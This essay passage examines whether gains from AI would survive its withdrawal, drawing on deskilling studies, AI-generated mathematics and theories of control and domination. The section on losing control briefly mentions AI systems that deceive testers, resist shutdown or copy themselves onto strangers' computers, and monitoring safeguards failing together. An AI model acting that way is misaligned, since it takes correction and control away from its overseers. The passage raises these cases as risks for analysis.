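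People can depend completely on a treatment, such as insulin, without depending on whoever discovered it. Eva Saxl, a Czech refugee with diabetes, was living in Shanghai during the Second World War when the Japanese occupation cut off insulin supplies. She and her husband followed a medical textbook to extract insulin from the pancreases of water buffalo, tested it on rabbits, and supplied other diabetics as well. They could do this because the Toronto researchers who first produced insulin had published their method. If an AI had discovered insulin and then shut down, the Saxls could have done the same. Some diabetics now wear pumps with software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Most of them rely on the software without depending on it, because if it failed they could go back to setting their own doses, though with worse control of their blood sugar.

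Gains in cancer treatment could be either lasting or maintained. Tumors evolve, and a drug that kills most of a tumor often leaves behind the cells that can resist it. Suppose an AI analyzed each patient's tumor every month and designed a new drug to match. After a shutdown, patients already cured would stay well. Those still in treatment could keep taking their latest drug until the tumor became resistant, which might take months. New patients would have to rely on older treatments, though oncologists could search the AI's past designs for one that fitted. The 95 percent reduction in cancer deaths that Amodei forecasts would be largely lasting if it came from prevention and one-time cures, and largely maintained if it came from repeatedly redesigned drugs.

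The gain from the Argus II retinal implant seemed lasting until part of the device broke. Second Sight, a California company, made it for people blinded by an inherited disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small processing unit, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light, enough for some to find a doorway or follow a crosswalk. More than 350 people received the implant. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the following year.

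Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described what followed in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2022. Many of the implants worked as well as before after the company withdrew, but the users had lost their source of repairs and spare parts. When a Dutch user's processing unit broke in 2020, he had to track down another without the company's help. A serious fault could therefore end a user's sight. Another manufacturer with the designs could have made the parts, but the users depended on one small company, and it ran short of money. Similar trouble could affect an AI treatment even if the AI itself never failed.

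### Results that nobody understands

Scientific knowledge is harder to classify. People can keep using a cure that AI discovered even if nobody knows why it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the British pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

But people who don't know why a cure works may ruin it by accident and not know how to restore it. In 1795 the Royal Navy began giving its sailors lemon juice, which prevented scurvy, though nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to limes from the West Indies, which contain much less of the vitamin. The mistake went unnoticed because steamships usually brought sailors back to fresh food before they fell ill. Then scurvy broke out on the navy's Arctic expedition of 1875, and doctors spent decades pursuing wrong explanations, such as tainted meat.

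The mathematics manuscripts that Klein describes are the largest collection so far of results in a similar condition. OpenAI published 722 of them on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI claims to have solved 63 percent of those completely and settled special cases of another 27 percent. A typical result took about three hours of computing.

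The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems computers cannot solve quickly even approximately. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving it for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and asked OpenAI's Astra model to piece together claims from all over the text. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician said he would have thrown one of the papers straight in the bin as a journal editor.

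These were first impressions, and bad writing is easier to fix than a proof no human can understand. But some of the difficulty persisted. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, said that an OpenAI proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, some technical difficulties in his research. Kim was glad to have the result but did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

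### What a machine-checked proof provides

Some of the manuscripts come with a second version of the proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check. Leech and colleagues say that 42 percent of the results have a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

If the proof checker Lean accepts an AI-written proof, readers can be confident that the theorem is true exactly as the Lean code states it, without having to trust the AI. A checked theorem is a lasting gain in the sense that Lean is an ordinary program, so anyone could check the proof again after every AI system had shut down.

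People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results. Checking a statement can be far less work than checking a proof. One of the manuscripts takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. The theorem implies that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$.

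A number theorist can use that bound without reading the 199 pages. To improve on it, she would probably need to know which part of the argument produces the figure 7/8 and whether a better method could lower it. Lean's approval doesn't tell her that. (Leech and colleagues do point to a follow-up paper, so the result has not been a dead end.)

She can't assume that Lean has checked the written paper either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate the problem with a simple claim, that

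$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$

is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They wrote a false proof that factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ this equals $-1$, although $p(0) = 1$. When they asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

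They found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion that OpenAI had released a month before the 722 manuscripts. In one place the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker one that requires five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

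Results without a Lean proof depend on human referees. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, and revised 14 others.

Mathematicians relied on work that no individual understood long before AI. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine says that no human had fully understood it. But its parts had human authors who could explain or correct them while they were alive. AI has since helped correct the proof. The company Axiom Math translated all of it into the proof-checking language Lean and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

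Computer programs are a closer comparison than older mathematics. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that mathematicians can learn from research on how programmers understand code. He studied this in the 1980s, partly through transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. A program can run for decades without anyone understanding it, but somebody has to understand it to change it. In April 2020, when unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's decades-old computer system, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew the programming language COBOL.

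A true theorem has an advantage over programs and drugs because no change in the world can make it false. If AI were shut down tomorrow, mathematicians would still have every theorem that Lean had checked, though they would need a long time to work out why the theorems were true. Nobody would lose health or income, since Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. He thinks people would find such uses once they understood the ideas, unless they left both the understanding and the applications to AI. An AI-designed antibiotic would be more vulnerable because bacteria would evolve resistance, and chemists who did not know how the drug worked would have to look for a replacement by trial and error.

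### Which of the forecast gains would last

Much of Amodei's medical forecast concerns discovery, and discoveries can last after the AI that made them is gone. Eradicated infections would stay eradicated, and children cured of genetic diseases would stay cured. Drugs and vaccines would remain available as long as people had the knowledge and factories to make them. If rentosertib proves effective, chemists will be able to produce it without the AI that designed it. People would lose the tenfold pace of discovery, and they would gradually lose some of the earlier gains against germs and tumors that keep changing.

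A lifespan of 150 is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the treatment does. Suppose a drug raised life expectancy to 150 by slowing aging, so that the risk of death doubled only every 26 years from age 30. A 100-year-old taking it would have the same risk as an ordinary 52-year-old. If the drug had prevented damage to her body, she could expect about 30 more years after losing access to it. If it had only suppressed the effects of damage that kept accumulating, her risk might jump to that of an ordinary 100-year-old, who has about two years left. A treatment that AI had to adjust constantly would expose many more people to such a loss than a pill that people could make without AI.

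Most of the forecast wealth would be a maintained gain, because an economy has to produce its income again every year. Some of it would survive a shutdown, including roads, houses, power stations and designs that people could still use. In Amodei's scenario of 20 percent annual growth, half of which comes from AI-enabled decisions, an income of $2,000 in a poor country would reach about $12,400 in ten years. Without that half, it would reach about $5,200. A country that lost its AI advisers after ten years would keep the ports and factories it had built on their advice, so its income would not fall straight back to $5,200. It could fall further if its people couldn't run those factories.

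Better screening and fewer clinical errors are maintained gains, but clinics can have them without becoming dependent if they keep enough trained staff. Avoiding dependence would be much harder under the forecast of high incomes without jobs, because machines would produce nearly everything and, after a generation, few people would have done the work they would need to take back.

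## What studies show about lost skills and withdrawn AI

Whether people could take work back from AI depends partly on whether they can still do it. Researchers have measured skill loss in doctors, pupils and programmers by testing them without AI before and after a period of working with it. Most of these studies cover minutes or months, while the forecasts concern decades. Two withdrawals of AI in 2026 offer a more direct but much cruder test.

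### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors who get used to AI help with colonoscopies do worse without it. Four Polish centers introduced the software at the end of 2021 for a trial that used it only on some dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648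 patients they examined unaided, or 22.4 percent. The data are consistent with a true drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Inexperience can't explain the drop, because the 19 doctors had worked for almost 28 years on average and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But AI may not have caused the drop, because other things changed at the centers that winter. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers filled the free appointments with people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the new patients were healthier, there were fewer adenomas to find. If the doctors were rushed, they might have missed more adenomas with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a drop, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients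 had come, or how long the doctors had spent looking.

Part of the decline may also have been a return to normal. The two centers that started with the highest detection rates fell furthest, one of them by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 percent. A center that happens to have an unusually good autumn will probably do worse in the winter, whether or not it uses AI. The researchers raise this possibility themselves. They had no similar centers that went through the same winter without AI, so they could not separate these causes from the effect of AI.

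An outside expert told the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions to new research, that the paper indicates that AI "still spots more cancers overall." But the paper's figures are for adenomas, and doctors using AI found more of them only in comparison with unaided examinations from the same months. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent when they worked alone before it arrived. If the software helps and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become so much less attentive that the software couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. They suggest that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit because the doctors in those trials also did their unaided examinations while they were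 getting used to AI. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't settle the matter.

### What happened in Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for a loss and found none.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5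 and 36.3 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first. AI had helped them while they used it, but they showed no lasting gain or loss of skill.

These results are weaker evidence against skill loss than they may seem. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error is also consistent with a fall in their detection rate to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as bad as the drop in Poland. The less experienced doctors began the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, and the extra practice in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

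The Polish doctors also did their unaided examinations while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after they had lost access to it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish drop might be temporary. A doctor who is used to the software catching what she misses might look less carefully even on days when it is off, then start looking carefully again once she knows it won't be back. If so, a shutdown would do little lasting damage to her skill.

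In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) examined a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same three years. Their unaided detection rate did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved over time. This is evidence against even a temporary drop in unaided detection, but it comes from one hospital, and its doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

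One study found a substantial drop, though there is a serious rival explanation for it, and two found none. A hospital that kept AI switched off to protect its doctors' skills would also lose the benefits of using it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for veterans. The study randomized whole facilities instead of individual patients. Detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others.

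### Pupils in Turkey

The doctors in these studies already had the skill before they used AI. People who use AI while they are still learning may never acquire the skill, and if the AI were shut down, they would have to learn it from the beginning.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with high school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey practiced math in three groups. One group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which was designed with input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only their usual materials, such as the textbook. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

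KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on the test. That would lower a score of 60 out of 100 to about 50. Pupils with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of the pupils without AI.

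This experiment was randomized, so the comparison is much stronger than the Polish one, and the plain chatbot very probably caused the lower scores. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used it as a crutch. The experiment can't show which feature of the tutor prevented the harm, because the tutor had both the hints and the teachers' input. It also tested pupils on the topic they had just practiced, so it provides little evidence about the effects of studying with a chatbot for years.

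A teacher relying on the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots taught the pupils a great deal, but neither left them better at mathematics than the textbook did. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar gap in another dataset, in which students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than in supervised exams that did not. That gap can't be attributed to AI, however, because exams and assignments also differ in format, timing and stakes.

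Some of the same researchers have since studied teachers. According to FutureEd, they followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey in the spring of 2025. Their draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, appeared in June 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. Alp Sungu, who worked on both studies, suspects that teachers put very little effort into the homework, lecture notes and lesson plans they had AI produce, and that the material wasn't good enough. If he is right, schools could have trouble repeating the success of GPT Tutor, which depended on teachers' input.

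### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 working adults, most of them professional or freelance programmers, and gave them two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A random half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

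The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 percent difference, but 4.15 is 15.4 percent of 27.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

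Shen and Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic or through its fellowship program, also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
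| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything to the assistant, and they scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener or better programmers. No one retested the participants a month later, when some of the difference might have disappeared.

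In the first trial run of the experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings, but about a quarter still used it. They eventually moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules.

### Giving up sooner

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can make people perform worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants had an assistant that had been given the answer to each problem. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and participants had to solve three more alone. They got 57 percent of these right, compared with 74 percent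 for people who had never had the assistant, and they skipped nearly twice as many.

Part of that difference came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed many weak participants from the group without AI but few from the other group, where the assistant could supply the answers. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71 percent of problems and the other group 77 percent. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

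In the AI group, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had an assistant. As with the programmers, participants chose how to use the assistant, though all the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants had missed some practice, and they had also just lost a helper that made the task easy. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to keep trying. A nurse whose software failed would have much stronger reasons. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could add up over years of daily use, which is possible, but their experiments were too short to test it.

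These trials suggest that the design of an AI system affects what its users can do without it. The evidence that design can prevent harm is stronger than the evidence that it can improve unaided skill. In Turkey, the tutoring version avoided the harm that the plain chatbot did, but it did not raise test scores. The Nigerian pupils who practiced English with a chatbot and a teacher did improve, but they also got extra lessons. Professional Go players improved by studying programs that beat them, but they had a strong reason to learn because they had to play their matches alone. Most people who use a chatbot at work don't have to prepare to work without it. A company could offer them a chatbot that gave only hints, but people in a hurry would probably use a different one.

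### Handing over judgment

It is harder to test whether people are losing the habit of making up their own minds than whether they are losing skills with right answers, such as arithmetic and programming. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this habit being lost in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Using an automated method that protected users' privacy, they searched for exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They also recorded circumstances that might make these outcomes more likely, such as a user treating the chatbot as an authority or being in a vulnerable state.

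Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which would amount to about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Conversations in which harm seemed to have happened were rarer than those in which it could have. The risk varied widely by subject. Software development made up about 40 percent of conversations and carried very little risk.

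These are rates per conversation, so the share of people affected could be higher, because frequent users have more chances of a bad exchange. The transcripts can't show what users would have decided alone, or whether they were getting worse at deciding. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband may be handing over the decision, or she may also be asking her sister and friends.

Handing over judgment and losing skill are different problems, so the low risk found in software by counting troubling conversations doesn't rule out a loss of skill. A programmer who has Claude write all his code may keep his beliefs and values and still learn as little about the library as the people at the top of Shen and Tamkin's table.

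### When losing a skill does no harm

Few people can now work out a square root with pencil and paper, and hardly anyone suffers for it. A calculator costs a few dollars, runs for years on a small solar cell and doesn't need a network. Many companies make them, and none can switch off the ones already sold. If someone presses the wrong key, a rough estimate will usually reveal the mistake. Under the withdrawal test, the loss of this skill hardly matters, because nothing is likely to take all the calculators away at once.

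It is easy to misjudge whether a skill is still needed. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching sailors to find their position by the stars because satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary. The skill was no more useful day to day in 2015, but the Academy began teaching it again that year, partly because the Navy had grown more worried that an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals.

A skill can also be worth keeping because people need it to check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will need to remember exact syntax less, since AI can supply it. They consider reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts more important, because people need those skills to tell whether AI-written code is right. Anthropic makes the same argument in its summary of the trial. Yet the AI users in the trial fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they most needed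 to supervise the assistant.

Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. A pupil who never solves an equation by hand will probably struggle with calculus. So the lower test scores in Turkey are more worrying than a similar drop among retired accountants would be.

For colonoscopy, the answer depends on whether patients do at least as well with the software as they did before it was introduced. If doctors using it find more adenomas than they used to find without it, and hospitals can count on having it, patients gain even if doctors' unaided skill fades. They would lose only if the software failed. But if the Polish figures reflect the effect of AI, patients may have been worse off even when the software was working, and keeping it constantly available would not fix that.

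### Two withdrawals in 2026

Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was out of service for about 18 days in mid-2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #175*, a newsletter on AI, calls the episode a short fiasco. In his view, it set a precedent for the government to order a model taken down on 90 minutes' notice, in this case because of a misunderstanding. In that time, a firm that needed the model to run its operations could save its work and tell its customers, but it could not hire or train anyone.

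Some of what users lost can be estimated from the performance of the alternatives. The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance projects an AI system can complete to a professional standard. Mowshowitz quotes results from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in which Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of projects, about twice as many as the next best model. Someone with 100 such projects would have needed people for about 84 of them when using Fable 5, and for about 92 after switching to the next best model. This is only a rough guide, because a model that can't finish a project may still save people hours on parts of it.

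Judging by these figures, the typical user relied on Fable 5 without depending on it. The suspension removed one model while its competitors stayed available, so it was closer to the law firm's problem of changing suppliers than to a general loss of AI. Competitors might not always be available, however. When Fable 5 returned, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still waiting for the government's verdict, so a single government could have restricted the leading models of two companies at once.

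In September, OpenAI paused its most capable models' use of tools, which let a model act through other software, for example by running code or searching the web. Without tools, a model can still explain how to fix a database but can't fix it itself. Such a pause would affect a firm that had given the model a long task to carry out alone far more than someone who used it to talk through a problem. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating these models, so at least some of the disruption was to its own research. The pause did not cover its less capable models.

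To learn how dependent customers were, researchers would need to know which jobs stopped or ran late, whether staff took them over or moved them to another model, and how good the results were. They could compare firms that had used Fable 5 heavily with similar firms that had used a competitor during the same weeks. This would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study, because anything else that changed that summer would have affected both groups.

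Finding only a small loss in such a comparison would be limited reassurance about the future. Fable 5 was new, and its users had recently done the same work with weaker AI or none, so their old methods were still in place and they had not had time to forget them. If AI is withdrawn in 20 years, many of the people affected will have learned their jobs with its help, and how much they can do alone may depend on whether it gave them hints or answers.

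## When dependence becomes a loss of control

People who can't manage without AI may still control it. A patient with a burst appendix depends on a surgeon but can refuse the operation, and a president depends on ministers to run the country but can sack them. People can also lose control of something they never needed. In 1935 scientists working for the sugar industry in Queensland, Australia, released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads did little to control the beetles, and the growers managed without their help, but Australia now has perhaps 200 million toads and no way of getting rid of them. An AI agent that copied itself onto strangers' computers would be a similar case.

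The withdrawal test therefore can't settle who is in control, because control is about what people can make AI do while it is running.

### What control requires

Someone who delegates a task keeps control of it only if she knows enough to judge the results, can say what she wants done, and can correct or dismiss whoever is doing it. She also needs another way to get it done, because nobody will take her threat of dismissal seriously if carrying it out would ruin her.

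A surgical patient has no control while under anesthetic, but she has control before and after. She agrees to a particular operation, can ask for a second opinion, and can usually find another surgeon. She can do all this without knowing how to operate, but she needs to know whether this surgeon's patients tend to do well, which she can't learn from her own case. Between 1991 and 1995, babies who had open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England died at about twice the rate of those at other English hospitals. Their parents had signed consent forms and could have asked to go elsewhere, but nobody had told them the figures.

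A retired teacher who lives on an investment fund and is too old to go back to work depends on the fund completely. She still has a good deal of control, because she can compare the fund's returns with the market's, choose how much risk to take, and move her savings to another manager within weeks. If every manager used the same AI to pick investments, moving her savings would not protect her from the AI's mistakes.

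Monarchs have a harder time, because each minister knows his own department better than the monarch does. In 1661 the young Louis XIV of France suspected his finance minister, Nicolas Fouquet, of cheating him. Louis could not audit the accounts alone, so he had Jean-Baptiste Colbert, an official who wanted Fouquet's power, check them. Dismissing Fouquet was risky because the crown borrowed partly on his personal credit, but with Colbert ready to take over, Louis ordered Fouquet's arrest.

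Governments might control AI in much the same way, by using one system to check another. But Colbert was useful because he stood to gain from exposing Fouquet, whereas two copies of one model might make the same mistakes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could lead to extinction, collapse or permanent disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that safeguards which look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or sources of information.

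A two-year-old has almost no control over her parents. She can influence them by crying, but she can't tell a good diet from a bad one or choose another family. Instead, she is protected by relatives, doctors and courts, who can judge how her parents treat her and, in bad cases, take over. This protection can work very well for her, but other people decide when to use it. A pet also depends on protection by others, but has less of it, since in many countries an owner may ask a vet to put down a healthy animal. Unlike a pet, the child will also grow up and run her own life.

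The teacher and the dog both depend on others for all their food, but the teacher has far more control because she can judge the people who manage her money and leave them.

### Formal and practical authority

By the early eighth century, the Merovingian kings of the Franks still sat on the throne and received ambassadors, but officials called mayors of the palace commanded the army and held most of the wealth. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, wrote that the last kings gave ambassadors only the answers that others had taught them. He had reason to exaggerate, because Charlemagne's father was the mayor of the palace who deposed the last of these kings in 751. But the kings had lost most of their power long before then.

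Sienicki and Sienicki think something similar could happen with AI. An organization might keep the legal right to shut a system down, and physical access to the machines, but have no other way to run the services that rely on it. Their criterion is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice".

Delegation can be reversible even if reversing it takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which Andrea hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. She can't have a drink tonight, but Bob is following her instructions, so she remains in charge. A city that needed two years to take its water system back from an AI could also be in control, provided it could tolerate the AI's decisions until then.

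Cost matters as well as time, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose a hospital group expects an AI system to be worth $v$ a year to it, while the best alternative would be worth $b$. Switching would cost $S$, which the group spreads over the $T$ years it would use the replacement. If the AI falls short of what the group wants by $x$ a year, dismissing it pays only when

$x > (v - b) + S/T$

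If the AI is supposed to be worth \$30 million a year, going back to human staff would be worth \$20 million a year, and switching would cost \$50 million spread over ten years, the group will tolerate a shortfall of up to \$15 million a year, half the AI's intended value. If a rival AI worth \$29 million a year were available and switching to it cost only \$10 million over the same period, the group would tolerate a shortfall of no more than \$2 million a year. But if there were no rival, switching still cost \$50 million, and the experienced staff had left, so that going back to human work was worth only \$5 million a year, the group would keep the AI until it was worth nothing.

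The term $v - b$ is the gain from using AI instead of the best alternative. The larger the gain, the more bad behavior people will accept from the AI before they give it up, even if switching takes no money or effort. To that extent, the benefits of AI weaken control over it, unless the alternatives improve too.

People can depend on a service and still control it if they can correct or replace whoever runs it without stopping the service. No rich country could shut down its electricity grid for a month without many deaths, but governments can fine the companies that run the grid, change their safety rules and replace their managers without cutting off the power. People could control AI in the same way if developers could fix a faulty model quickly, or if a different model without the same flaw could take over its work.

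Requiring a person to approve each of the AI's decisions may not help much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI's risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its errors when that took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. The task was minor, and a doctor with a patient's life at stake might take more care. But a doctor who approves 300 recommendations a day may not have time to check each one carefully. Sienicki and Sienicki say that reviewers need adequate information, competence and time, and must be able to refuse in practice.

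### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This definition could cover a system that people were able to switch off, but only at extreme cost.

However, the report's section on loss of control covers AI systems that actively undermine human oversight, for example by deceiving the people who test them or resisting shutdown. A footnote excludes passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too much on AI for decisions or other important functions. The report covers part of that problem in its section on human autonomy, which is mainly about how AI affects individuals' thinking, decisions and relationships. Neither section has much on the hospital group that depends too heavily on an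 obedient AI to stop using it.

It makes sense to treat the two problems separately because they require different evidence. To estimate the risk that an AI will evade its overseers, researchers need to know what it can do and how it tends to behave. To find out whether a hospital could stop using its AI, they need to know about the hospital's staff, contracts and budget. But even if tests found no disobedient AI, a society could still be unable to take back the decisions it had handed over to AI.

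The definition's words "outside anyone's control" also exclude a case in which one company has complete control of an AI that everyone else depends on, even though nearly everyone would have lost control of it. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, found that definitions of "loss of control" vary widely. Some describe losing reliable direction or oversight, while others require that people have no clear way to regain control.

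Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment much more strictly than a loss of practical control. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic means of regaining it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous. Failing to regain influence by a certain date would not prove the loss permanent. For example, a country that couldn't dismiss its AI this year might have lost practical control without being permanently disempowered, since it could spend the next ten years training people to take over.

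### Pettit's kindly master

An AI that people can't realistically dismiss might still do exactly what they want. The hospital's AI could fall \$15 million short without being dismissed, but it might never fall short. According to Pettit, people in this position can be unfree even if nothing bad happens to them.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces his view to the ancient Romans, who considered a slave unfree even if a gentle master left him alone for years, because he could do as he liked only with the master's permission. A slave who learned to stay on his master's good side would have an easier life but be no freer. Pettit gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker can say what she likes, but she still depends on the employer's will.

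Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or making a credible threat to do any of these. He is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and managing one's own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides much of that protection, and social norms can provide some.

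Pettit objects to depending on someone else's will, and he distinguishes freedom in this sense from self-sufficiency. Diabetics can't be self-sufficient, but they needn't be at the mercy of insulin makers if the law controls those companies. By the same reasoning, needing AI would not in itself make anyone unfree, though Pettit's paper is not about AI.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's earlier work to an AI far more intelligent than people. Sparrow argues that making such an AI friendly would not make people free, since "the pets of kind owners are still pets." A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. In Sparrow's view, an AI that was able to harm people would dominate them even if it were certain never to want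 to.

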